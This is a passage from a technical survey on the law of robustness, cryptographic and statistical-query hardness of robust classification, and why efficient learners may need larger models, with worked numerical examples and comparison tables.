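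It is hard to tell whether photographs satisfy isoperimetry. They fill only a small part of the space of possible pixel values, so the relevant d may be much smaller than the number of pixels. Bubeck and Sellke show that, for data on a surface with enough positive curvature, the law holds with the dimension of the surface in place of d. For real images this dimension is a guess, and Bubeck and Sellke's comparisons with MNIST and with ImageNet, a collection of millions of photographs, depend on that guess.

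Wu and colleagues dropped isoperimetry and proved a bound of order √(n/p), without the factor of d, for any distribution on a ball of radius 1. A function with Lipschitz constant L can vary by up to 2L on such a ball, so without isoperimetry its values can spread over a range of order L instead of L/√d. In the example with 10,000 parameters, the bound falls from 10 to 1. About n parameters may therefore be enough for a smooth fit on some data, though a lower bound can't prove this. Their result also holds for other measures of distance, including the largest change to any pixel, for which Bubeck and Sellke only conjecture a version of their own result.

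Wu and colleagues proved a further bound of order n^(1/d), which holds for every function, regardless of its number of parameters. If n inputs share a ball in d dimensions, many of them have a neighbour within a distance of order n^(−1/d), and noisy labels often differ between neighbours. With n = 10,000, ignoring constants, the bound is 100 in two dimensions but only about 1.1 in 100 dimensions. So when the dimension is low, extra examples make a smooth fit harder, and a larger model doesn't help. Extra examples helped in the tasks of Schmidt and colleagues because the learner averaged them, whereas a model that fits every noisy label has to accommodate each new one.

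Peter's extensions lie between these results and the original. For many distributions, the probability of a deviation of size t shrinks like exp(−t), which is slower than the exp(−t²) that isoperimetry requires. Peter proved that the rate √(nd/p) still holds for these distributions when p times a logarithmic factor is at most 61n. He also constructed an example in which the rate fails for a much larger class, so some limit on p is necessary.

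The limit matters because, according to the law, a fully smooth fit takes about nd parameters, which is more than 61n when d is large. At that end of the trade-off, only a weaker bound of order n√d/p remains, which Bubeck and Sellke had sketched for a closely related condition. The weaker bound implies that a smooth fit takes at least n√d parameters, or 100,000 in the example instead of a million.

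The other three extensions cover mixtures of sources that are concentrated to different degrees, models with several outputs, and examples that depend on one another in sequence. Peter keeps the same dependence on n, d and p in each case. With K outputs, the bound on the ordinary Lipschitz constant is weaker by a factor of √K, unless the noise is independent of the input.

### From smoothness to robust classification

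For a classifier, the Lipschitz constant can mislead. Dividing the score f by 100 makes it a hundred times smoother and changes none of the answers. von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Robustness*, therefore replace it with class stability, the average distance from a fresh input to the nearest input that gets a different answer. They take a finite class of classifiers and let p be the logarithm of its size, which plays the part of the parameter count. Suppose that even the best classifier in the class errs on at least a fraction ε of fresh inputs, because of noise or because no member matches the true rule. Under mild conditions on the shape of the classes, and with p at least n, any member whose training error is lower than this best error rate by ε has a class stability of at most order

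(1/ε) · √(p/(nd))

when d is large. In the running example, with constants and ε left out, that is 0.1 for p = 10,000 and 1 for p = 1,000,000.

Class stability is more informative about robust risk than the Lipschitz constant is, because it is an average over fresh inputs. If the average distance from an input to the nearest point where the classifier's answer changes is 0.1, at most a fifth of inputs can be 0.5 or more from such a point. With two classes, an attacker who can move inputs by slightly more than 0.5 can then make the classifier err on at least 80% of them. So for data that meet the conditions, a small model that fits the noise has a high robust risk against an attacker with a large enough budget.

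The result is weaker for networks with continuous parameters. Rounding no longer works directly, because a tiny change in a parameter can flip every answer. For example, the score w·tanh(x) changes sign when w goes from slightly positive to slightly negative. Von Berg and colleagues instead bound the average size of the score divided by its Lipschitz constant, and show that this ratio can be high only if p is about nd. The ratio is never larger than the class stability, so a small network could have a low ratio and still be stable.

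They also measured stability in networks of different widths, trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10 to at least 99% training accuracy. They estimated how far each input could be moved before the network's answer changed, by attacking it with increasing perturbation budgets. For fully connected networks with eight hidden layers on CIFAR-10, stability increased with width and then levelled off, while test accuracy stayed around 50%. The experiments varied the width but kept the datasets fixed, so they support the claim that larger networks are more stable but don't test whether the required size grows like nd.

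Bubeck and Sellke called the relation between their law and robust performance on new data "a fantastic open problem". *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) addresses part of it. If a model has Lipschitz constant L and average squared training error R, an attacker with budget r can raise that training error to at most (√R + Lr)². On new inputs, no model's expected squared error is below σ², with or without an attacker. For the labels with 10% flips, σ² = 0.36. A model with R = 0.16, L = 1 and r = 0.1 then has a training error under attack of at most (0.4 + 0.1)² = 0.25, so its expected error under attack on new data is at least 0.11 higher. A model can thus be smooth and fit its training data well under attack without doing as well on new inputs.

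More and colleagues use this gap to derive a lower bound on L of order n^(1/d), the same as Wu and colleagues' bound. When they consider only functions with a small error under attack, the bound also depends on the attacker's budget, and as n grows it levels off at (σ − √(σ² − ε))/r, which is 2 in this example. Neither bound includes the number of parameters, so their result doesn't show how large a model must be to have a low robust risk.

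Size alone does not make a model robust, either. According to Peter's survey of related work, Bombari and colleagues found in 2023 that random-features models, in which training adjusts only the last layer and the earlier weights stay random, are not robust at any size. For the neural tangent kernel model, another simplified kind of network, about nd parameters were enough to match the law when the activations were suitable.

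## Robust classifiers that exist but cannot be learned efficiently

Even when a robust classifier exists and there is enough data to identify it, finding it may take too long. Between May 2018 and June 2019, three papers constructed tasks in which computing time is the only obstacle. Bubeck and colleagues wrote the first two and presented them as a single paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2019. Degwekar and colleagues wrote the third, partly to fix a weakness in the second.

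### Learning from averages

According to the survey *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025), proving that an ordinary-looking learning problem is hard for every efficient algorithm currently requires an assumption at least as strong as P ≠ NP. Bubeck and colleagues' May 2018 paper instead restricts the kind of learner it considers.

They used the statistical query model, which Kearns had introduced to study learning from noisy data. In this model, the learner chooses a function h with values between 0 and 1, and an oracle returns the average of h over each class, with an error of at most τ. The learner never sees individual examples. If h is 1 for pictures with a dark top-left pixel and 0 for all others, for example, the oracle returns the approximate share of such pictures in each class. After a number of queries, the learner must output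 a classifier. A learner with ordinary data can simulate T queries with roughly T/τ² examples, so 100 queries at a precision of 0.01 take about a million examples.

Many standard methods use data only through averages. Bubeck and colleagues include in this group logistic regression, support vector machines and stochastic gradient descent, the usual way to train neural networks. A gradient averaged over the whole data distribution amounts to a set of statistical queries, but in practice each step of stochastic gradient descent uses a small batch of individual examples, which may contain information that averages lose. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, therefore warns that statistical-query bounds apply most cleanly to noisy gradient descent on the whole distribution and do not automatically apply to every form of stochastic gradient descent.

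Parity is an example of a problem where averages can lose much of the information in individual examples. Each input is a string of d random bits, and the label records whether a secret subset of the positions contains an odd number of ones. A query that measures correlation with the label to within τ can detect at most 1/τ² subsets out of the 2^d possible. With d = 100 and τ = 0.001, that is a million out of about 10³⁰, so the learner needs on the order of 10²⁴ queries. The problem is easy with individual examples, because each one gives a linear equation modulo 2, and slightly more than 100 equations usually determine the subset.

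### A hidden subspace

The task in the May 2018 paper also makes two classes hard to distinguish by averages, but it uses real numbers instead of bits. It is built from two distributions on a line. The first takes the values −1 and 1 with probability 1/2 each. The second takes the value 0 with probability 2/3, and −√3 and √3 with probability 1/6 each. Both have the same first three moments (the averages of x, x² and x³) as the standard normal distribution: 0, 1 and 0. They first differ in the fourth moment, which is 1 for the first and 3 for the second. But every value of the first is at least 0.73 away from every value of the second, so a single number is enough to tell which distribution it came from.

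The two distributions can be hidden along a secret direction in a space of d dimensions. Along that direction, inputs of one class follow the first distribution and inputs of the other class follow the second. In all perpendicular directions, both classes follow the normal distribution. Anyone who knows the secret direction can classify an input by measuring it along that direction. But in 100 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.1 with the secret one. Along such a direction, the fourth moments of the two classes are 2.9998 and 3, because the original difference of 2 is multiplied by 0.1⁴. Distributions with 10 and 11 suitably chosen values agree on their first 19 moments, and the difference in their 20th moments is multiplied by 0.1²⁰.

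Bubeck and colleagues use distributions with m and m + 1 values and add a little normal noise. The values of the two distributions are only about 1/√m apart, so a larger m hides the direction better but leaves less room for perturbations. To widen the gap, they hide k perpendicular directions instead of one. A classifier given all k directions checks each one separately and compares the counts. To change its answer, an attacker has to move the input along many of these directions at once, which takes a distance on the order of √(k/m). In the proof, k can exceed m by a factor of nearly log d, so the tolerated change can grow almost as fast as √(log d). Typical inputs have length √d, so at d = 10,000, ignoring constants, the classifier tolerates a change of about 3 to an input of length 100.

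To prove the lower bound, the paper draws the hidden subspace, spanned by the k directions, from an exponentially large family in which any two subspaces are nearly perpendicular, with cosines of at most d^(−0.49). Because the moments match, only high powers of these cosines remain in the calculation, so a single query can distinguish the two classes from pure normal noise for only a tiny fraction of the subspaces. For all the others, the oracle may answer as if both classes were pure noise. A learner therefore needs exponentially many queries to do noticeably better than guessing. This holds even if the oracle's errors are exponentially small, a precision that no efficient learner could reach with real examples.

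So far, even ordinary learning is hard. Bubeck and colleagues make it easy by adding one coordinate, which is 0 for one class and an arbitrarily small number ρ for the other. A linear classifier can determine the label from this coordinate alone, just as a network could recognize cat pictures by a faint watermark if every one of them had it. An attacker with a budget slightly above ρ can erase the difference, which leaves the learner with the original hard task. A classifier based on the hidden subspace doesn't need the added coordinate, and a learner with unlimited computation can find such a classifier from a number of examples proportional to d.

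The bound applies only to statistical query algorithms, so it would matter less if other algorithms solved the task easily. Nearest-neighbour classification, which compares a new input with individual training examples, is outside the statistical query model, but Bubeck and colleagues expected it to need exponentially many examples for this task. They also noted that the only problems with known polynomial-time algorithms despite exponential statistical query bounds involved linear equations over finite fields, as parity does.

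That list has since grown. *Lattice-Based Methods Surpass Sum-of-Squares in Clustering* (2021) shows that LLL, an algorithm that finds short vectors in lattices, can recover a hidden direction exactly from d + 1 examples. According to *SQ Lower Bounds for Non-Gaussian Component Analysis with Weaker Assumptions* (2024), methods of this kind outperform every efficient statistical query algorithm when the hidden distribution is discrete and matches many moments of the normal distribution. The unblurred values −1 and 1 above form a discrete distribution. Bubeck and colleagues blurred theirs, so these methods don't directly apply. Still, a statistical query bound for a task with real numbers is weaker evidence of general hardness than it seemed in 2018.

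### A generator with a trapdoor

The second paper, from November 2018, covers every efficient learner but relies on a cryptographic assumption. Let N be the product of two large primes p and q. A number is a quadratic residue modulo N if it is the remainder when some perfect square is divided by N. For instance, 37 is a quadratic residue modulo 77, because 24² = 576 = 7 × 77 + 37. Someone who knows p and q can quickly recognise quadratic residues by checking each prime separately. The quadratic residuosity assumption is that without p and q, no efficient algorithm can tell quadratic residues from non-residues that pass a standard quick test.

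Bubeck and colleagues used this assumption through a reversed version of the Blum–Blum–Shub pseudorandom generator from 1986. The seed determines a quadratic residue x₀. The generator then repeatedly takes square roots modulo N and outputs 1 for each odd root and 0 for each even one. Most numbers that have a square root modulo N have four, but if p and q both leave remainder 3 when divided by 4, exactly one of the four is itself a quadratic residue, and the generator takes that one. A usable N has hundreds of digits, but in a small example with N = 77 and x₀ = 4, the roots are 9, 25, 16 and then 4 again, so the output begins 1, 1, 0, 0.

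One class consists of seeds followed by the generator's output, and the other consists of random strings of the same length. The primes p and q act as a trapdoor, a secret that makes a hard problem easy. Anyone who has them can recompute the square roots from the seed and compare the bits. Without them, no efficient algorithm can distinguish the classes, even though the seed is visible. As before, an added coordinate reveals the label and makes ordinary learning easy, but the attacker can erase it.

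An unbounded classifier tolerates much larger changes here than in the hidden-subspace task, because generated strings are rare. Suppose the seed has 100 bits and the whole string has 1,000. There are at most 2¹⁰⁰ generated strings, and each has fewer than 2⁷²² strings within 200 flips, so fewer than 2⁸²² of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strings lie within 200 flips of a generated one. A classifier that answers "generated" for everything within 100 flips of a generated string is still right on every generated string after an attacker flips 100 bits. It can be wrong only on random strings that started within 200 flips of a generated one, which are a fraction below 2^(−178) of all random strings.

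Bubeck and colleagues described their robust classifier as efficient too, because checking a string with p and q is fast. Degwekar and colleagues pointed out that this fast check works only on unperturbed strings. If the attacker changes the seed, the check starts from the wrong number. The classifier can still try every possible correction, but this is efficient only for a constant number of flipped bits. A 1,000-bit string has about 167 million possible corrections of up to three bits, and about 2.6 × 10²³ of exactly ten bits.

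In 2019 nobody knew whether p and q allow a better method, even against an attacker who deletes only the number from which the check starts. For larger budgets, then, the task may have no efficient robust classifier, and the difficulty would be in running the classifier rather than learning it.

Cryptographers have since built codes with the missing property. Those in *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes* (2024) look random to anyone without the key, but someone with the key can still recognise them when a constant fraction of their bits is wrong. *High-Rate Public-Key Pseudorandom Codes for Edit Errors* (2026) restates the guarantee for any channel that flips at most a fixed fraction (less than half) of the bits. Such codes could probably replace the generator in this task, but a guarantee about channels may not cover an unbounded attacker who works out the key and uses it to choose which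 bits to flip.

### A pseudorandom function inside an error-correcting code

Degwekar and colleagues solved the problem with an ordinary error-correcting code, assuming only that one-way functions exist. They also used a pseudorandom function, which is a function F_k with a secret key k whose values no efficient observer can tell from independent coin flips, even when the observer chooses the inputs. While a pseudorandom generator produces one long string, a pseudorandom function with 100-bit inputs acts like a table of 2¹⁰⁰ random bits, and anyone with the key can compute any entry directly. Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali showed in 1986 how to build such functions from one-way functions.

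To produce an example, the data source does the following:

1. It draws a random string x and computes the bit F_k(x).
2. For class 0 it forms the message (x, F_k(x)). For class 1 it flips the last bit, which gives (x, 1 − F_k(x)).
3. It encodes the message as a string of m bits, using a code that corrects up to m/8 errors.
4. It puts the label in front as one extra bit.

For instance, if x = 0110 and F_k(x) = 1, the message is 01101 for class 0 and 01100 for class 1.

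An ordinary learner only has to read the first bit. The attacker sets that bit to 0 in every input, which takes at most one flip. A classifier that has the key ignores the first bit, decodes the rest to recover x and the last bit of the message, and compares that last bit with F_k(x). If the encoded string has 8,000 bits, this classifier is still correct after any 1,000 flips.

A learner without the key can also decode its training examples and use the labels to work out F_k for every x in the sample. But a newly drawn x is almost certainly not in the sample. If x has 100 bits and the learner has seen a million examples, the chance that it has seen the new x is below 10⁻²⁴. An efficient learner that predicted F_k at new inputs noticeably better than a coin flip could also tell F_k from a random function, which contradicts the definition of a pseudorandom function. So an attack on a single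 bit reduces every efficient learner to guessing, while the classifier with the key tolerates flips in an eighth of the string. Degwekar and colleagues note that better codes raise this fraction to nearly a quarter, and they sketch a more elaborate version that would raise it to nearly half.

The robust classifier is also small. All possible classifiers share the same code and the same procedure for computing F, so the model size, as Garg and colleagues measure it, is the length of the key. An unbounded learner could find a working key by trying them all, but no efficient learner succeeds, however large its model.

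The construction shares a limitation with the hidden subspace. Kearns and Valiant had already used pseudorandom functions to build a task that is hard to learn in the ordinary sense, and adding the code and the label bit makes it a task about robustness. Degwekar and colleagues acknowledge that the hardness comes from the pseudorandom function, not the perturbations. An efficient learner also learns very little about the two classes. It can read the label bit but can't generate new examples of either.

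### Codewords hidden by noise

In two further tasks, an efficient learner can learn the classes exactly and fails only when the attacker adds noise. The first uses a linear code, a set of m-bit strings in which the sum of any two, modulo 2, is also in the set. One class is the codewords, and the other is the codewords with every bit flipped. Given enough examples, a learner can find the code by solving linear equations. It can then classify every unperturbed input correctly and generate new ones, without any added label bit.

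The attacker flips a few bits at random, so the learner has to recognise noisy codewords. Under the learning parity with noise (LPN) assumption, no efficient algorithm can tell noisy codewords of a random code from random strings. Flipping every bit of a random string produces another random string, so flipped noisy codewords also look random to efficient algorithms, which therefore cannot tell the two classes apart.

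The difficulty depends on the noise rate. In a random linear code, each bit of the codeword is the parity of some of n secret bits. A simple attack picks n bits of the noisy codeword and solves for the secret, which succeeds only if none of those bits is wrong. With n = 10,000 and a noise rate of (log n)/n, or about 0.09%, this works about once in 10,000 tries. At 1/√n, or 1%, the chance is about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴, and at 10% it is about 10⁻⁴⁵⁸. Better algorithms exist, but the fastest one that Degwekar and colleagues cite still takes time 2^(O(n/log n)).

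More noise also makes the problem harder for a classifier that uses secret information. At a noise rate of about 1/√n, a code can be chosen together with a trapdoor. For n = 10,000 and strings of 8n = 80,000 bits, the trapdoor is a list of 10,000 secret checks, each covering 31 positions. In every codeword, each check covers an even number of ones. Since 31 is odd, flipping every bit of the codeword makes all of these counts odd. Inputs of the first class therefore pass every check, and inputs of the second class fail every check.

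Almost certainly, no position belongs to more than 31 checks. An attacker who flips 100 bits can then change the results of at most 3,100 checks, and the majority of the 10,000 still gives the right class. (The published proof counts an input as second-class if more than n checks fail, which is impossible with n checks, but a threshold of n/2 works.)

A learner can also compute valid checks from its examples, but these typically cover about half of all positions, so a few dozen random flips make their results useless. An efficient method for finding the 31-position checks would contradict the LPN assumption. Under that assumption, no efficient learner can do better than guessing after 31 random flips.

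The second task relies on learning with errors, or LWE, which replaces bits by whole numbers modulo q. The attacker may change every coordinate, but each only by a limited amount. Adding q/2 to every coordinate of the vectors in the first class gives the second class. A secret check selects coordinates whose sum, in the first class, is a multiple of q. Suppose q = 1,000 and the check covers 25 coordinates. Changing each coordinate by at most 8 moves the sum by at most 200, so the remainder modulo 1,000 stays within 200 of 0 for the first class and within 200 of 500 for the second. In general, the classifier with the trapdoor tolerates changes of up to q/(4m) per coordinate, where m is the number of coordinates.

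In both tasks, a computationally unbounded classifier would tolerate much larger changes, with flips in a constant fraction of the bits in one and changes of a constant fraction of q in the other. Degwekar and colleagues attribute the gap to random codes being harder to decode than codes designed for decoding. They also consider these two tasks more natural than the one with the pseudorandom function, because people studied noisy codewords long before robust learning, but they call this judgement subjective.

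### When no efficient classifier is robust

If the secret function is too hard to compute, even a perfect learner can't find an efficient robust classifier. Degwekar and colleagues replace F_k with a fixed function g that no efficient algorithm can predict noticeably better than a coin flip. Such functions can be proved to exist without any assumption, because there are far more functions than small circuits to compute them. An unbounded classifier can decode the input and compute g(x), so it tolerates m/8 flips as before. Once the attacker has erased the label bit, no efficient classifier does noticeably better than guessing.

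In that version, the data source would also need to compute g, so no efficient process could generate the data. A second version uses a one-way permutation f, a one-way function that maps n-bit strings to n-bit strings without collisions, and a hard-core bit b(x), which is easy to compute from x but unpredictable from f(x). The source picks x first and encodes f(x) together with b(x) or its opposite. It can generate examples easily because it has x, but robustly classifying them is hard because the classifier receives only f(x).

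A noisy linear code without planted checks also works if the attacker can flip a constant fraction of the bits. This version assumes a stronger form of LPN, in which even unlimited time spent studying the code in advance would not produce a short trapdoor.

### Comparing the assumptions

The statistical query bound needs no hardness assumption and would hold even if P equalled NP, because it relies on limiting the information a learner receives and allows unlimited computation between queries. However, it covers only learners that use data through averages, whereas the cryptographic results cover every efficient learner if their assumptions hold.

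It would be better to assume only P ≠ NP, but this is difficult. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness* (2025) explains that NP-hardness concerns the worst case, whereas a learner only has to do well on randomly drawn examples. The paper still derives lower bounds for ordinary learning from NP-hardness by taking into account how many examples the learner uses.

The existence of one-way functions is the weakest of the cryptographic assumptions. LPN, LWE and quadratic residuosity each imply it, as do hard-to-learn robust tasks of the kind described here. No known proof shows that any one of LPN, LWE and quadratic residuosity is weaker than another. The table puts quadratic residuosity last because a large quantum computer would break it by using Shor's 1994 algorithm to find p and q from N. The second paper's hardness result would then lose its basis.

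No comparable attack on LPN or LWE is publicly known. *Quantum Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes* (2026) assumes that LPN is hard even for quantum algorithms running in time 2^(O(√n)). Anthropic's recent quantum algorithm targets structured lattices, while the LWE task uses matrices that are almost uniformly random.

| Assumption | Task | Change that an efficient robust classifier tolerates | Effect of a large quantum computer |
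|---|---|---|---|
| None, but the learner may use only statistical queries | Hidden subspace | Length of nearly √(log d), for inputs of length √d | No assumption to break |
| None | Hard function inside a code | No efficient robust classifier exists | No assumption to break |
| One-way functions exist | Pseudorandom function inside a code | m/8 flips in m bits | Safe unless every candidate falls |
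| One-way permutations exist | Hard-core bit inside a code | No efficient robust classifier exists | Safe unless every candidate falls |
| LPN with a noise rate of about 1/√n | Codewords with planted checks | √n flips in 8n bits | No efficient attack known |
| LWE | Vectors modulo q with a trapdoor | q/(4m) in each of m coordinates | No efficient attack known |
| Quadratic residuosity | Blum–Blum–Shub generator | A constant number of flips | Broken |

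## Why an efficient learner may need a larger model

The main task of Garg and colleagues might explain why training produces large models that work, because an efficient learner can solve it, but only with a larger model than an unbounded learner needs. The hard tasks of the previous section can't explain this, because no efficient learner succeeds at them, whatever the size of its model.

A size gap might arise with a familiar kind of rule. A spam filter could reject any message that meets every condition on at least one of three lists. Logicians call this a 3-term DNF formula. With 100 yes-or-no features there are at most 3³⁰⁰ such rules, because each list can require, forbid or ignore each feature, so 476 bits are enough to specify a rule. Mannor and Shalev-Shwartz (2010), in *The computational complexity of learning*, explain that no efficient learner can always output a rule of this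 form unless RP = NP, which would mean that randomised algorithms can quickly solve every problem in NP. An efficient learner can avoid this difficulty by adding two new features for every choice of three conditions and fitting a linear classifier to them, but that classifier has 16 million weights.

This doesn't prove that the large model is necessary, since another efficient learner might find a compact model in another form. Decatur, Goldreich and Ron (1997), in *Computational Sample Complexity*, faced the same problem when studying how many examples a learner needs. For rules with k lists and n features, the usual efficient learner needs a number of examples that depends on nᵏ, while kn examples are enough for a learner with unlimited computation, but nobody had shown that every efficient learner needs more than that. So they constructed tasks for which they could prove that every efficient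 learner needs more examples than an unlimited one, assuming that one-way functions exist. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness* credits them with the first result of this kind.

In the basic construction, one part of the rule is a pseudorandom function and the other part encodes the function's seed so sparsely that reading it takes many examples. A computationally unbounded learner needs fewer examples because it can work out the seed from the function's values. An efficient learner with enough examples also learns the seed, so its model can be just as short. A gap in the number of examples therefore doesn't imply a gap in model size.

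### Predicting labels from a hidden string

Garg and colleagues start from a simple task with a hidden string P of α bits. Each input x is a random string of the same length, and its label is the inner product of x and P modulo 2. The label is therefore 1 if the number of positions where both strings have a 1 is odd, and 0 if it is even. For example, x = 1101 and P = 1011 both have a 1 in the first and fourth positions, so the label is 0. This is the parity problem from the previous section, and the 1s in P mark the secret subset.

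Suppose first that P is uniformly random. Then a good model must be almost as long as P, even if the learner has unlimited time. Before training, P has α bits of min-entropy, and a model of α − m bits leaves at least m of them, in the averaged sense described earlier. One might expect a model that lacks a tenth of P to be wrong on a small share of inputs. In fact, it can do almost no better than guessing, because each label depends on about half of the bits of P at once. The best possible predictor is right with probability at most

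1/2 + (1/2) · 2^(−m/2)

To see why, fix a model and draw two candidates, P and P′, independently from the distribution that remains given that model. For a given x, let b be the difference between the probabilities of the labels 0 and 1. Then b² equals the probability that P and P′ give x the same label minus the probability that they give it different ones. If P and P′ differ anywhere, they agree on a random x exactly half of the time, so these pairs add nothing to the average of b² over x. That average is therefore the probability that P = P′, which is at most 2^(−m). The typical size of b is then at most 2^(−m/2), and the best guess for a given x is right with probability (1 + |b|)/2. This is a special case of the leftover hash lemma, a standard tool for turning partly unpredictable strings into nearly perfect random bits.

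For an 8-bit P and a 4-bit model, accuracy is at most 62.5%. A model that stores the first half of P gets 53%, because those bits determine the label only when the last four bits of x are all zero, which happens for one input in 16. On the other inputs, its accuracy is 50%. For a P of 1,000 bits, a model of 960 bits is right at most 50.00005% of the time. A model that is right more than two thirds of the time can be at most three bits shorter than P.

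When P is truly random, limited computation makes almost no difference to the size of the model. An efficient learner can treat each example as a linear equation, solve for P and store its α bits. An unbounded learner's model can be at most a few bits smaller.

### Replacing the random string with a generated one

The size gap appears when P is the output of a pseudorandom generator with a seed of λ bits. In the earlier example, with a 100-bit seed and a 10,000-bit output, an unbounded learner can search for a seed that fits the training labels and store only that seed. The resulting 100-bit model is quick to use because it only expands the seed into P and computes the inner product.

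An efficient learner can still find P by solving equations, so it can have the complete string in memory. But it can't shorten the string by much without ruining its predictions. Suppose that some efficient learner outputs models of at most α/2 bits and errs on fewer than a third of inputs. Anyone could then use it to test whether a given string P came from the generator or is truly random:

1. Draw random inputs and label them with P.
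2. Run the learner on these examples to get a model.
3. Draw a fresh input x and check whether the model's prediction matches the inner product of x and P.

If P came from the generator, the prediction is right with probability above 2/3. If P is truly random, the model is far too short, so the prediction is right about half of the time. These probabilities differ by at least about 1/6, but a pseudorandom generator allows only a negligible difference for any efficient test, so no such learner exists.

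Unlike the result about 3-term DNF formulas, this argument covers models of every form. It shows that an efficient learner can't find the seed or any other short summary of P that is good enough for prediction, since the test would work just as well with any such summary. Because the argument averages over random seeds, the learner fails on typical seeds, not just a few hard ones.

The proof allows any polynomial number of training examples, so collecting more data doesn't let an efficient learner output a smaller model. An efficient learner also needs more data than an unbounded one. Each label reveals at most one bit about P, so by the same reasoning an efficient learner needs nearly α examples, or nearly 10,000 here. An unbounded learner needs about 140. Each wrong candidate for P fits 140 random examples with probability 2^(−140), and there are only 2¹⁰⁰ seeds, so the chance that any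 wrong candidate fits them all is about 10⁻¹². Someone who tried only efficient learners could easily conclude that the task itself requires thousands of examples and a model of thousands of bits.

### A toy case with a 3-bit seed

Suppose the generator has a 3-bit seed and an 8-bit output. The table lists its eight outputs, which are arbitrary, and the labels each would give to three training inputs.

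| Seed | P | Label of 10010000 | Label of 01001010 | Label of 10000001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 01101001 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 001 | 11010100 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 010 | 00111010 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 011 | 10100111 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 100 | 11101100 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 101 | 00010111 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 110 | 10011101 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 111 | 01000110 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If all three training labels are 1, a learner that goes through the table finds that only the seed 101 fits. It outputs a 3-bit model after three examples.

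A learner that uses Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving linear equations, treats P as eight unknown bits instead of using the table. The input 10010000 with label 1 gives the equation P₁ + P₄ = 1, modulo 2, and the input 10000001 with label 1 gives P₁ + P₈ = 1. Adding the two equations eliminates P₁ and shows that P₄ and P₈ are equal. Three independent equations reduce the 256 possible strings to 32, and eight reduce them to one. The learner ends up with the 8-bit model 00010111, which makes the same predictions as the seed.

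With eight seeds, the search is as easy as the elimination. With a 100-bit seed, there are about 1.3 × 10³⁰ candidates, and checking them all at 10¹⁸ a second would take about 40,000 years. Eliminating 10,000 unknown bits takes around 10¹² steps, which an ordinary computer can do in minutes at most.

Elimination requires error-free labels. If even a small constant fraction were wrong, the task would become a learning parity with noise (LPN) problem, which no efficient learner could solve with a model of any size under the LPN assumption. The size gap here thus arises with clean labels, whereas the law of robustness needs noisy ones. Elimination also uses individual examples, so the task is unlearnable for a learner restricted to statistical queries.

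### Keeping the inputs short

So far, P and each input have α bits. A model that needs α bits is unsurprising in that case, since an ordinary linear classifier also has one weight per coordinate. To get models much larger than their inputs, Garg and colleagues make each label depend on only a small part of P. An input now consists of a short random string u and an n-bit string x. A fixed procedure called a sampler turns u into a set of n positions in P, and the label is the inner product of x with the bits of P at those positions. Any part of P may matter for the next input, so the model still has to contain nearly all the information in P.

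The sampler must spread its positions well across P. Suppose P has a million bits, n is 1,000, and a model stores the first half of P. If the sampler always chose 1,000 consecutive positions, the model would have every bit it needs for about half of the inputs. By guessing the other labels, it would be right about 75% of the time. If the positions are scattered at random, around 500 of them fall in the half the model doesn't store for almost every input, and the model can only guess. But choosing 1,000 positions independently from a million takes about 20,000 random bits, which would have to be part of the input and would make it about twenty times as long as x alone.

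In *On Constructing Locally Computable Extractors and Cryptosystems in the Bounded Storage Model*, Vadhan (2003) showed how to choose the positions with far fewer random bits. One of his methods takes a random walk on an expander graph, a well-connected network with few links per node. Nisan and Zuckerman had already proved that a well-chosen sample of a string is as unpredictable per bit as the whole string, up to a logarithmic factor. Vadhan reduced this loss to an arbitrarily small constant, 3τ. If the string has at least δ bits of min-entropy per bit of length, the sample has at least δ − 3τ, except with a small probability of failure.

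In the proof about model size, a model of α/2 bits leaves P with more than 1/4 of a bit of min-entropy per position, except with probability 2^(−α/4). The sampled part then has more than 1/5 of a bit per position. For n = 1,000, the total is more than 200 bits. By the formula above, the model therefore beats guessing by at most 2^(−101), plus the sampler's negligible probability of failure.

Vadhan's own purpose was encryption against an eavesdropper with unlimited computing power but limited storage. Maurer introduced this setting in 1992. A public source broadcasts more random bits than anyone can record, and two people who share a short key use it to select the same few positions. The eavesdropper has to decide what to store before learning the key, and so can't predict the selected bits. In the learning task, the model corresponds to the eavesdropper's storage and the string u to the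 key. The learner has to decide what to put in the model before the next u arrives, and no amount of computation afterwards can recover information that the model lacks. The pseudorandom generator is needed only to let a learner with unlimited computation use a smaller model.

With the sampler, an input is about n log λ bits long, and α can be any larger polynomial in λ. Garg and colleagues give the example n = λ^0.1 and α = λ⁵, where the inputs are shorter than the seed.

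### The sizes and the number of examples

The full task of Garg and colleagues also contains a second hidden string, of β bits, which matters only when an attacker changes the inputs. Their Theorem 20 gives model sizes and numbers of examples with which a learner can reach any target error ε, with or without an attack:

| Learner | Model size in bits | Number of examples, up to a constant factor |
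|---|---|---|
| Unbounded | 2λ | λ/ε |
| Efficient | α + β | (α + β)/ε |

Predicting unperturbed inputs doesn't require the second string, so a model of λ bits is enough for an unbounded learner and a model of α bits is enough for an efficient one. Theorem 21 gives the matching lower bound by showing that no efficient learner whose models have at most α/2 bits can get its error below 1/3, even on unperturbed inputs.

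The numbers of examples follow from the bound for finite families in the section on data, with 2^(2λ) candidate functions for the unbounded learner and 2^(α+β) for the efficient one. The efficient learner can use any string that satisfies all the equations, even if it isn't the true P, because with this many examples a string that predicts badly almost certainly violates at least one equation.

For unperturbed inputs, with λ = 100 and α = λ⁵ = 10¹⁰, the unbounded learner's model has 100 bits, while every efficient learner needs a model of more than 5 billion bits, or 625 megabytes. To reach an error of 1%, the unbounded learner needs on the order of 10,000 examples and an efficient learner on the order of a trillion. These figures only illustrate the scale, since the theorems guarantee nothing at a particular λ.

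A higher power of λ makes the ratio between the two sizes larger, so no fixed factor bounds it. But α can't grow exponentially, because the efficient learner wouldn't have time to output a model that large. So in tasks where efficient learning is possible, the efficient learner's model has polynomial size.

Theorem 21 does not settle the values between α/2, which is too small, and α, which is enough. In the simpler task with long inputs, the formula narrows this gap to a few bits.

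### Why prediction must be efficient too

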